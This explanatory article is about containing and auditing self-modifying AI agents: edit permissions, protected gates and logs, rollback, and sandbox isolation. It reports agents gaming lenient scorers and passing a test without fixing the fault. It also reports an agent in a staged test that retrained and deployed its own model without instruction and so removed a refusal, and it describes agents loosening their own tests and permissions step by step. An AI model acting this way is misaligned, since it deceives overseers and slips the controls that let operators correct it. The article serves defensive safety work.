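# Sandboxing self-modifying AI systems and auditing their rollback history

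## How a system rewrites its own code, and what containing and auditing it mean

A self-modifying AI system changes the code, prompts, tools or weights that determine its own later behaviour. Many current examples are coding agents, which consist of a large language model and a harness, an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and stores its memory. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that an agent revises while it works, and points out that this is technically easy because the harness is code stored in files and a coding agent already has tools for editing files.

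Anyone who runs a self-modifying system has to keep it within limits while it changes and be able to show afterwards that it stayed within them. Both jobs are harder than with ordinary software because the system may have changed its own code since it was last tested.

### One cycle of self-modification

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name. It is a good worked example because the researchers published its algorithm, its costs and many of its edits. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they use benchmark tests instead.

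The language model's weights stay frozen while the agents modify the harness, a Python repository. The starting version was deliberately simple, with a single prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and a tool for viewing files and overwriting them whole. An outer program, which the agents cannot edit, keeps an archive of versions and chooses which one to modify next.

A cycle begins with a weighted random draw from the archive. Each version's weight is s × h, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n). Here α is the fraction of benchmark tasks the version solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. With no children, a version that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Nine working children would reduce the first version's weight to 0.05 as well. The draw therefore favours versions that score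 well and have few working children, but every version that has not solved all the tasks has some chance of being picked.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's source code and the log of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as an issue, the kind of request programmers file against a project. (Because the diagnosing model sees the hidden tests, the system could cheat by tailoring solutions to them. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and report no sign of this.) The parent then works on the issue as it would on any other coding job, but in its own repository. The result is a candidate, a new version of the system that is not yet in use.

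The candidate first attempts 10 benchmark tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, candidates that solve over 40% and rank among the top two in the archive go on to a set of 200. The outer program then archives every candidate that compiles and can still edit a codebase, along with its score, and discards the rest. A candidate doesn't have to outscore its parent to be kept. In the line that led to the best final version on SWE-bench, a child scored worse than its parent twice.

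Only 51.3% of the versions generated on SWE-bench kept the ability to edit code, even though this is a basic requirement. Passing the check is weak evidence about safety, since it covers only function. The check also runs each version before anyone knows whether it is broken, so the isolation has to be in place before the test begins.

### The 2025 scores and what came after

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 iterations, each producing one new version, the SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The full Polyglot benchmark started at 14.2% and ended at 30.7%. The score rose more on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, so some of that gain was probably specific to those tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about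 $22,000. The edits were ones a human developer might make, such as adding a tool that replaces one string in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or a workflow that makes several attempts and has another model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the original version wrote every modification, so that earlier improvements could not help produce later ones, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%. When the program kept just the latest working version instead of an archive, the score reached 23.0%. The archive therefore helps the search succeed. It also serves as the safety record, but because it is kept for search, it may lack information an auditor would want.

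Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, got a similar result around the same time with a simpler rule that always lets the best version so far write the next one. Their agent went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks over 15 iterations, but its score fluctuated, from 47% at iteration 9 to 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, some of that fluctuation is noise, but an operator who activated each new version as it arrived would at times have been running one that scored much lower than an earlier version.

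All of these scores are now out of date. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, at 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench where the Darwin Gödel Machine scores 53.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system at 78.3% on a 60-task subset and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system ran on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the difference may not come entirely from better self-modification. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) treats SWE-bench Verified, the human-filtered set that Zhang and colleagues used, as historical context because it no longer reliably separates the leading coding systems.

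Designs for self-modifying systems have advanced further than measurements of them. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares several past runs, including runs from other lines of descent, before it edits itself. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* covers a variant whose improvement procedure is itself editable. Exo's agent revises its harness in the middle of a task. By 6 August 2026, a live instance of Ouroboros named Hope had run for 161 days across seven communication channels while rewriting its own implementation. Ouroboros's headline score of 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, came from a frozen version and not from Hope, so it is little evidence of how the live instance changed.

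The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. Containment is needed whether or not self-improvement accelerates, because a system that has changed itself, even without getting better, has not been tested in its current form.

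### Which changes count as self-modification

Most of the code a coding agent writes, such as a repair to a user's web shop, does not change the agent itself. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods. They write the agent at round t as A(t) = (S, H, θ), where S is assets such as memory, skills and tools, H is the architecture that organises execution, and θ is the model's parameters, or weights. A change to the user's program does not alter any of these. Even a system that searches for better algorithms, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, falls outside their definition of a self-evolving agent if the search improves only the task programs.

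Editing a harness, in the broad sense, means changing S or H. The change is text, so a reviewer can compare the old and new files. Changing weights means changing θ through further training. Zhou and colleagues observe that as updates go deeper, a lesson can influence more decisions and becomes harder to attribute or reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits only the harness. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts but leave that to future work.

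In general, a system modifies itself only when a later run uses the change, so writing a new harness is not yet self-modification either. Zhou and colleagues call this defining transition "adoption into later execution". In the survey's notation, the system proposes a candidate Ã(t+1), and then A(t+1) = Ã(t+1) if something accepts the candidate, and A(t+1) = A(t) otherwise. Activation is the step at which a candidate becomes the running version. The gate is the check that a candidate must pass first, and it has to be outside the system's reach, or the system could edit it too.

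Activation differs between systems. In Ouroboros, a reviewed commit (a recorded change to the repository) becomes the program that handles later work. In Exo, a component called the guardian builds the candidate and swaps it in while the task continues. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archived version takes effect only when the outer program selects it as a parent and that version's code writes the next candidate. An auditor will therefore get different numbers from counting archive entries and counting activations, and the activation count matters more for most purposes.

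Zhou and colleagues also require that the change demonstrably improve later work. That requirement suits a survey of methods that claim improvement, but it is wrong for anyone responsible for containment, who needs to catch changes that make the system worse, or better at something unwanted.

### Three questions to keep apart

Safety in this area involves three separate questions: what the system could do, what it did, and what an operator can undo. Discussions tend to conflate them, but each requires different tools, and answering one well does not answer the others.

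What a system could do depends on its sandbox and on the protected layer. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes, network and resources a program can reach. The protected layer is the code, data and credentials that the system cannot edit, including the gate and the log. Containment means that the system's effects stayed within the intended limits. A sandbox is a means to containment, but a description of the sandbox does not settle whether containment held, because a strict sandbox can have a flaw and an agent with no sandbox may happen to stay within the limits.

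Auditors establish what the system did from records, which cover only what somebody arranged to record. A log records events as they occur. An append-only log accepts new entries but allows nobody to change or remove old ones; Krentsel and colleagues state this as the rule that the history at any step must be a prefix of the history at the next. Tamper evidence is a weaker but often more practical property, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Lineage is the record of which version descends from which, by what change and on what evidence. Provenance is signed evidence of the source, tools and steps used to build a program, and it helps show that the version on the machine is the one in the record.

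Operators undo changes through rollback, which returns code, stored data or the environment to an earlier recorded state. Restoring last week's code leaves this week's memory in place unless the operator restores that too. Krentsel and colleagues model the running system as durable data, a sandbox with its files and processes, and the active policy (the editable part of the harness), and they provide a separate way to restore each.

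Rollback also requires a record of the earlier state. *EvoUndo* (2026) gives the example of a system that changes a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. The new configuration contains only the 60, so undoing the change requires a saved copy of the old value. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change, because if it did not, the correct repair is to delete it.

*L3M* (2026), a design for another self-extending harness, sorts tool actions into four classes by how far the harness can reverse them. Some actions change nothing, some can be fully reversed, and some are irreversible. In the fourth class, the harness can restore the agent's own state, but the action may already have had an external effect, which is a change outside the sandbox, such as a sent message or a write to another party's system. This class is the easiest to misjudge, because after the rollback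 the local files look as if nothing had happened.

An agent that holds a credential for an email account can send email, whether or not it ever does. If it sends a message, the log may contain an entry, and that entry may be accurate and protected from alteration. Even if the operator then restores every file, the recipient still has the email.

### The safety claim for the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues report that all execution and self-modification took place in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits, and that the agents had limited network access and could not modify the host machine. The researchers monitored performance and code changes. They say the archive gave them a "complete, auditable lineage" of changes and evaluations, which made rollback and later analysis possible. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary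 by Sakana AI, which worked on the project, says that the work ran under human supervision and also describes the archive as a traceable lineage of every change.

These precautions look sensible for a research run on public code, with no version deployed in a real development environment. But the safety discussion offers limited evidence that they work. It describes the safeguards without reporting any attempt to break them, and several of the descriptions are vague on details an auditor would question.

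The human supervisors, for instance, watched and reviewed but did not decide which changes went in, since Zhang and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the system evaluated its proposed changes without any human intervention. The limits on editing are also unclear. The safety discussion confines modifications to the agent's own Python codebase, but the ethics statement says "codebase and evaluation harnesses", which, read literally, would let the system edit the programs that score it. This may only be careless wording, but the two readings describe very different experiments.

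It is also unclear whether the record is "complete". Under the published algorithm, candidates that fail the basic check never enter the archive, and on SWE-bench nearly half of all candidates failed it. A plot from one of the runs marks versions without the basic editing ability, so some record of the failures evidently survived. It matters which record this was and whether it covers every candidate that executed, because discarded candidates ran in the sandbox too.

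The archive proved useful at least once. Sakana AI credits it with exposing a version that earned a perfect score on a test without fixing the fault the test measured. This is good evidence that the archive helped reviewers find a bad change inside the experiment, but it has little bearing on whether anything escaped the sandbox. The rollback claim is also narrow. Nobody had used these agents in live settings, so rolling back meant little more than choosing older code. An operator of a system like Hope would also have to deal with five months of memory and sent messages.

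## Deciding what the system may edit and who approves a change

The Darwin Gödel Machine's published safety statements contradict each other on whether the agents could edit the programs that scored them. Operators have to decide this for their own system before the first candidate runs, because a system that can edit its own scorer can raise its score without improving. A workable rule is to put anything that could change the system's score, permissions, record or means of recovery in the protected layer and let the system edit the rest.

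### What the rule covers

The most familiar reason to limit what a system may edit is to stop it from changing its own grade. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a research agent that can revise its own harness. The agent can edit a "genome", which holds whatever it may have good reason to change, but it cannot write to the kernel, which holds whatever would let it change its grade. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) extends this protection to logs. It calls for keeping them and the grading scripts in read-only storage outside the sandbox, so that the system can neither pass a test by altering it nor make up log entries.

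Permissions need separate treatment because a self-modifying system keeps writing new tools. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An agent may write a tool for sending email, but the tool should do nothing until someone outside the editable layer supplies a credential. The paper also recommends permissions that expire, and lists revoking them when dependencies change as an open problem. For example, if a reviewer lets a tool use a mail account and the agent later rewrites a library that the tool calls, the permission carries over to behaviour that nobody reviewed.

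The list includes means of recovery because of a problem Krentsel and colleagues call fate-sharing. When an agent repairs itself with the same code it is editing, one bad edit can disable both the agent and the repair procedure.

To apply the rule, an operator has to look at what an edit would do, because the file type doesn't reliably show this. An agent can be allowed to edit tests it writes to check its own work, but not tests that determine whether a change is activated. Similarly, a timeout that controls how long a tool waits for a web page is an ordinary setting, but one that stops a runaway process is a permission.

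Small edits need the same scrutiny. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes an agent whose successive edits loosen a test, then a permission, then an approval requirement, and calls this pattern "progressive envelope degradation". A reviewer who saw each edit separately, labeled as self-improvement, could easily approve all of them. Putting the gate's tests, the permissions and the approval settings in a protected layer rules out these edits.

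Read access matters too, because agents are now strong enough to game any scorer they can read, according to Ganesan. The Infinity Machine's kernel therefore shows agents only a public score and, where a task has hidden data, evaluates the result by a private score that no agent sees. The private score helps only when there is hidden data. For problems with an exact checker, it comes from running the same program again in the kernel's own sandbox.

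### Three places to draw the line

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets its agents edit only their own harness. The outer loop, which they can't edit, turns a failed task into an instruction for the next edit, so the agents write the changes but don't decide what kind of change to try.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes that fixed step as a bottleneck. It argues that the step works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, while an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not. The paper's system, DGM-Hyperagents, is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the past evaluation results and the number of iterations left. It may change any part of the codebase, including its own procedure.

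Making the improvement procedure editable seems to help outside coding. On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, The Decoder reports that the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. On predicting which papers a conference would accept, it rose from 0.0 to 0.710, while an established static baseline scored 0.630. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the system only matched its predecessor. Zhang and colleagues also tested hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics on grading maths solutions, where they still produced good task agents. Nearly all of that benefit came from the meta agent, so the changes to the improvement procedure were useful beyond the tasks on which they evolved.

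The main experiments kept evaluation and parent selection fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify these too, and they report preliminary results with editable parent selection. Evaluation clearly belongs in the protected layer. Parent selection does too, although it doesn't alter any version's score, because these systems activate an archived version by selecting it as a parent. A system that rewrote parent selection would therefore control its own activation.

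Making the improvement procedure editable is less risky than it sounds as long as the system cannot edit the gate, because the gate tests each candidate regardless of how it was produced. The operator does become less able to predict what kinds of change the system will attempt. The hyperagents also built their own persistent memory and performance tracking. An auditor who finds these next to the official archive should rely on the archive, because the hyperagents can edit their own records.

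Exo leaves even more to the agent, which can revise its prompts, tools, context handling and method of self-improvement without an outer loop or a benchmark. The protected core holds the execution history, a versioned store for memory and other artifacts, the credentials, the sandbox interface and the guardian, which is Exo's gate. The core does few things, but the core runtime, including the protected mechanisms, is about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the starting policy.

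| | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents | Exo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task harness | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for finding improvements | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Choice of the next version to run | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Agent requests, guardian decides |
| Check on candidates | Fixed benchmark | Fixed benchmark | Fixed; by default, a successful build |
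| Record | Archive in the outer program | Archive in the outer program | Append-only history in the core |

Exo's wide editable layer saved money on repetitive work. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday applications, the agent passed 96.9% of held-out tasks with or without self-editing, but self-editing cut the cost per task from $0.359 to $0.141. On quests in the online game RuneScape, where little repeats, Exo cost more per point than either of two ordinary harnesses. An operator whose work varies that much has less reason to accept the risk of a wide editable layer.

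### Exo's two contracts

With so much editable, a lot depends on what the core guarantees. Krentsel and colleagues set this out formally. They write the state of the system at step t as

s(t) = (d(t), e(t), π(t))

where d is the durable data, e is the sandbox environment and π is the active policy. The policy chooses an operation a(t), and a protected mechanism K carries it out:

s(t+1) = K(s(t), a(t))

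The storage contract begins with the append-only rule. Let H(d) be the execution history, which contains messages, tool calls with their results, and policy replacements. The contract requires that

H(d(t)) ≼ H(d(t+1))

where ≼ means "is a prefix of". If the history is now (A, B, C), it may become (A, B, C, D) but never (A, C) or (A, X, C). Memory and artifacts can take new values, but the store has to keep the old ones.

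The replacement contract has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' rule for adopting a candidate. The guardian G examines the current state s(t) and a candidate π′. If G(s(t), π′) = 1, the candidate replaces the current version, so π(t+1) = π′. Otherwise the current version stays, so π(t+1) = π(t). A replacement preserves the durable data, leaves the sandbox unchanged and adds an entry to the history.

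Suppose the agent is changing its policy to keep fewer old messages in its prompt. Exo mounts the policy's source code in the sandbox, so the agent edits it like any other file. This changes e but not π, and the old program is still running. The agent then requests a replacement, and the guardian tries to build it. If the build fails, π stays the same and the history records the request and the failure. If the build succeeds, the new program continues the same task with the same data. In one RuneScape run, the agent edited itself sixteen times.

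### What the proof establishes and what it assumes

Krentsel and colleagues prove that no finite sequence of operations and self-edits can break the storage contract if the initial state satisfies the contract, every operation that affects protected state goes through K, and every operation that K permits preserves the contract.

The proof is by induction. The first premise is the base case. Now suppose the contract holds at step t. The policy's next operation on protected state goes through K, which either adds to the history or leaves it unchanged, so the contract holds at step t+1, even if the operation replaces the policy. The contract therefore holds after any finite number of steps.

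A similar argument applies to the policies themselves. If the first policy had some program property C, and the guardian accepts only candidates that have C, then every policy had C when it was installed, because each step either keeps the current policy or installs one that the guardian accepted.

The argument's main strength is that it assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its edits. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes much the same boundary, in which an agent revises its own written rules but its tools cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the test cases or the record of accepted changes. However, the design assumes a non-adversarial agent and claims no defence against one that manipulates the evaluator or preserves a behaviour through some other channel.

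The difficult premise in Exo's proof is the second, which assumes what computer security calls complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected object passes through the check. The proof cannot establish that a system meets this condition. If the agent can write directly to the file that holds the history, or can reach an administrator's delete command, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that system. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Exo's broadly writable development configuration does not enforce the restrictions. An auditor who receives the proof as evidence should first find out which configuration was running, and then test whether the agent's account could reach the stored history without passing through the check.

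The result about policies depends entirely on C. Exo's default guardian checks only that the candidate builds, so the proof guarantees only that every installed policy could be built. A version that builds but has lost its editing tool would pass, though even the Darwin Gödel Machine's basic check would have rejected it. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians, such as a second model that inspects the change, a trial in a copy of the environment, or a person who sees the revision and the evidence for it before approving. They would let the agent propose further tests but require independent authorisation for any change to the acceptance criteria.

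The storage contract also doesn't guarantee that anything gets recorded. Every sequence is a prefix of itself, so a store that never records an entry satisfies the contract. The contract prevents the loss of existing entries, but someone still has to build K so that it writes an entry for every event that matters. Detecting changes made by a person with direct access to the disk requires tamper-evident storage. The contracts also don't guarantee that the system keeps working. A policy that hangs violates neither of them, and stopping it takes an authority outside the policy.

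### A gate that measures candidates

In the Infinity Machine, a meta agent searches records of recent runs for a weakness and proposes one limited edit to the genome. It attaches a manifest with the evidence, the suspected cause and the improvements it predicts. The gate tests much more than whether the candidate builds. The kernel compares the predictions with the results and uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

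Before running anything, the kernel checks that the edit changes only genome files, at most 12 of them, and leaves every kernel file byte-for-byte identical. It then grades the candidate against the incumbent, the version in use, on three held-in tasks (parsing a data file, planning a route and colouring a graph) and two held-out tasks (merging intervals and packing bins). The candidate passes only if neither its held-in nor its held-out score falls by more than 0.03, a margin for noise, and it costs at most 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the candidate for human review instead of activating it.

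Suppose an incumbent scores 0.60 on the held-in tasks and 0.65 on the held-out tasks, at a cost of $3.00. A candidate then needs at least 0.57 and 0.62, and may cost up to $4.50. Here are three invented candidates that have all passed the file checks:

| Candidate | Held-in score | Held-out score | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.63 | $3.60 (1.2 times) | Accept |
| B | 0.70 | 0.72 | $5.10 (1.7 times) | Reject on cost |
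| C | 0.93 | 0.97 | $2.70 (0.9 times) | Hold for human review |

The gate accepts A because its drop of 0.02 on the held-out tasks is within the noise margin. B does better on both sets but still fails. C gains 0.33 and 0.32 and costs less. This could be a real advance, but a fault in the scorer would produce the same numbers, so a person has to review it.

The gate has made one real decision, on a candidate that resembled B. The candidate added to its playbook four lessons that the system had drawn from 16 earlier runs, including not to repeat searches that earlier notes had already covered. The held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the gate rejected the candidate because the cost rose 2.02-fold, from $2.72 to $5.50. Ganesan notes that the gain is within noise, since each task ran only once, and concludes that there is no evidence yet that the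 system improves itself on these problems.

This is very little experience for judging a gate. The gate has never accepted a change that a later audit could examine. The incumbent also had a perfect score on the held-out tasks, so a change could lower that score but not raise it.

Another weakness would show only over many decisions. The gate compares each candidate with the current incumbent, so the allowances accumulate. Five acceptances in a row at 1.5 times the cost would make the system cost about 7.6 times as much as the original, and the held-out score could slip by 0.03 at each step. Shah and Kathrotia limit this kind of drift by defining their gate as a comparison with the starting harness and by fixing a token budget. They also require that the changed code ran during the test. Otherwise, a candidate could pass simply because none of the tasks used the part that changed. An operator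 could add all three safeguards to a gate like Ganesan's with modest effort.

### When the protected scorer is wrong

Ganesan's agents could not edit the kernel's scorers, but they gamed lenient ones four times, usually within a single iteration. They did this while searching for solutions to research problems, not at the self-modification gate, though the gate also depends on automatic scorers. Of 104 recorded runs in the main campaigns, 39 beat the solution they started from, and eight of those gains were wholly or partly due to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

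In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading the reports is an easy check. A human-review threshold like the gate's would have missed at least one case, where an invalid answer scored 0.8127 and the best confirmed answer 0.80. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but did not systematically search the traces for them.

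In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent chooses the research problem and writes the scorer for it, and machine checks replace human approval. The kernel runs the scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to build invalid solutions that the scorer will accept. At the end, another agent checks the result without seeing the scorer.

One of the three autonomous runs searched for a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The smallest known network for 31 inputs used 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task reversed the score range, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

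Every check passed. The second agent produced 23 files meant to fool the scorer, and the scorer correctly rejected them all, but these files tested only which networks it accepted, not how it ranked them. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two figures disagreed but didn't work out why. The ranking mistake did no damage only because no run found a smaller network. If one had, the kernel would have ranked that network below its parent, and the final report would have left it out.

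The cases with known answers already included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons, and looking at their scores side by side would have shown that the order was wrong. Ganesan proposes adding this check. People make the mistake too. Ganesan reversed a score range by hand on a chip-design task, but caught it before any agent ran.

Protecting a scorer stops the system from changing it but doesn't make it correct. In this case, the system had written the scorer that the kernel then protected. An auditor should ask who wrote each item in the protected layer, as well as who can edit it now.

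The operator's own changes need a record too. Three times, Ganesan manually wrote new lists of the search strategies that the kernel assigns to agents. The preprint treats these as kernel changes that shaped later results, but none of them went through the gate. An auditor who reviewed only the gate's decisions would find one rejected candidate and miss the harness changes that mattered most.

### Where the system ends

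All of these designs assume that the operator knows what the system consists of, which includes more than the code repository. In September 2026 Irregular, a lab that tests AI systems, assigned a coding agent to maintain an AI application. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent ran on Qwen, an open-weights model from Alibaba. The testers told it that users were getting wrong answers to queries in an invented language, asked it to make sure the application handled them, and gave it full shell access.

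In one test, an agent retrained the model behind an application and deployed the new version, though it could have changed the application's code instead. Nobody had told it to train or deploy anything. The agent ran on the same model, so it had replaced part of itself. The new model could reproduce three of six fictitious private values that the testers had planted in the training data. In a second test, retraining removed a refusal that the testers had trained into the model.

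This press account of a staged test doesn't show how often such things happen in practice, but it does show how a sensible-looking boundary can miss the most important component. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the foundation model as part of the agent, as Zhou and colleagues do, and by that definition the agent clearly modified itself. A gate that compares files in the harness repository would have found no difference. Exo's guardian acts only when the agent asks to replace its policy, and here the policy could stay the same while the model underneath it changed.

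The remedy is to treat the model's weights, the server that runs them, and the credentials for training and deployment as permissions, and therefore keep them in the protected layer. If an agent has to maintain an application that uses a model, the operator can also run the agent on a separate copy of that model, which the agent cannot access.

Some systems deliberately change their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded maths problems and a programming workspace. In eight reported sessions under their second protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint has not been peer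 reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

Fan, Liu and their co-authors want a person to approve every model that a model makes. That seems a reasonable default while such models are rare, but nobody can read a list of altered weights the way a reviewer reads an edited prompt. The reviewer would have to rely on test scores, and a mistake in the scorer would lead to a wrong decision, as it did with Ganesan's kernel. Human approval is more useful where the reviewer can see something that the gate doesn't measure, such as a new tool's request for access to a mail account.

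## Building and running candidates in isolation

A gate tests candidates by running them, and often has to build them first. The operator therefore needs an isolated environment where a bad candidate can do little harm, and has to clear it out before the next candidate arrives.

### The procedure in order

The operator first creates a fresh environment from a fixed image, which is a stored file system with its programs. A file left behind by one candidate could change how the next one behaves and make its score unreliable, so the operator does not reuse an old environment, even though that would be quicker. According to NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, the company's NemoClaw sandbox for agents selects its standard image by digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. If NemoClaw cannot find and validate the right image, it does not create a sandbox.

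The build then turns the candidate's source code and libraries into a runnable program. Building requires permissions that testing does not, so the two belong in separate stages. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of installing JavaScript packages, which requires network access and permission to write to the package folder. The later tests should have neither permission.

For the test stage, the operator mounts (makes visible inside the sandbox) only the files the candidate needs, and makes them read-only where possible. The candidate gets a scratch directory for everything it writes. Credentials stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

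The network stays off except for a channel to the language model, which a coding agent needs if its harness runs inside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design that gives each job its own virtual machine, with a virtual socket through which the host offers only selected channels. With a channel like this, a program on the host can forward requests to the model and add the access key itself, so the candidate never holds the key.

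The operator also sets limits on time, memory, processes and spending. NemoClaw allows 512 processes and 65,536 open files, while Docker, the common container software, allows about a million open files by default. But a shell opened in a running NemoClaw sandbox starts outside the group of processes these limits cover, so NVIDIA advises setting both limits in the container runtime where this matters.

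Runs spend money on calls to the model, so their spending has to be tracked outside the sandbox. In the Infinity Machine, the kernel checks before each call whether the run has reached its cap, which is $4 by default. A run that has spent $3.90 can therefore still make a call that costs $0.50 and finish at $4.40. Ganesan also sets a budget for the whole session, and no new runs can start once it is used up.

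By the end of a test, the candidate may have altered anything it could write to, including files the scorer would use. The operator therefore copies out only the result, such as a patch to a program, and scores it in a second, clean sandbox. The Infinity Machine does this for every solution, and its kernel keeps its own record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's report. The second sandbox needs the same restrictions as the first, because scoring a patch usually means running it.

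At the end, even for failed candidates, the operator saves the source, logs and scores elsewhere and destroys both environments. If a failure needs investigation, Wang and Zheng's sandbox can hold a candidate's file changes separately until someone merges or discards them. It does not capture network effects this way.

### What separates a candidate from the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory, network connections and devices. Programs request access to these through system calls. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in which code handles those calls, and a flaw in that code may let a program escape isolation.

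A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Linux does this with namespaces, which limit what the processes can see, and cgroups, which limit the resources they can use. Every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* notes, a kernel bug affects all of them. gVisor's developers, who offer a competing approach, state that "containers are not a sandbox."

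System-call filters make the kernel refuse certain requests. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines two Linux features: Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on a request's details, such as the address of a new connection. The host's kernel still carries out every request that passes the filter. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on shared machines.

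A user-space kernel handles a sandboxed program's system calls itself. gVisor's *Security Model* describes one, the Sentry, which has its own implementation of each supported call and passes none directly to the host. The Sentry can make only a restricted set of host calls, so a program that exploited a bug in it would still face that restriction.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a host program called the virtual machine monitor. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a macOS sandbox for coding agents, argues that this protects the host because the agent interacts with the guest kernel and would have to break out of the monitor to reach the host. The monitor should therefore be small. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) puts QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, at over 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built the Firecracker monitor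 for short cloud jobs and reports that it has 96% fewer lines than QEMU (AWS, 2020). Firecracker's lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the devices a normal computer has.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that a small runtime executes. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains that the code can access only one assigned block of memory. The paper calls the result "bulletproof", which is too strong, since the runtime can have bugs and the operator decides which outside functions the code can call. A more practical problem is that programs have to be compiled to WebAssembly. That may suit a single tool, but a coding agent needs shells, compilers and test suites. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) compares virtual machines, containers and WebAssembly as packaging methods, and says that only virtual machines can carry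 unmodified complex applications closely tied to an operating system.

Separate hardware removes the shared kernel and the shared processor. Sharing a processor can expose data through side channels, where one program infers another's data from the behaviour of the hardware they share. gVisor offers no general protection against these. Even with a separate machine, isolation still depends on its network connections and management software, and the operator has to restore the machine to a clean state after each candidate runs.

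| Mechanism | Code the operator has to trust | Main cost | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel, container runtime | Weak barrier against kernel bugs; some overhead | About 260–300 ms (Docker) |
| System-call filter | Host kernel, filter rules, any supervisor | Detailed rules for each tool | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| User-space kernel | Sentry, the host calls it uses | Slower file and network operations | About 200 ms (gVisor) |
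| MicroVM | Monitor, host virtualisation code, processor | Separate guest kernel; no graphics processors in Firecracker | Under 125 ms for a minimal guest; 2–3 s for full Ubuntu |
| WebAssembly | Runtime, functions the host provides | Porting programs | No comparable figure |
| Separate hardware | Firmware, network controls, reset procedure | A whole machine | Depends on the machine |

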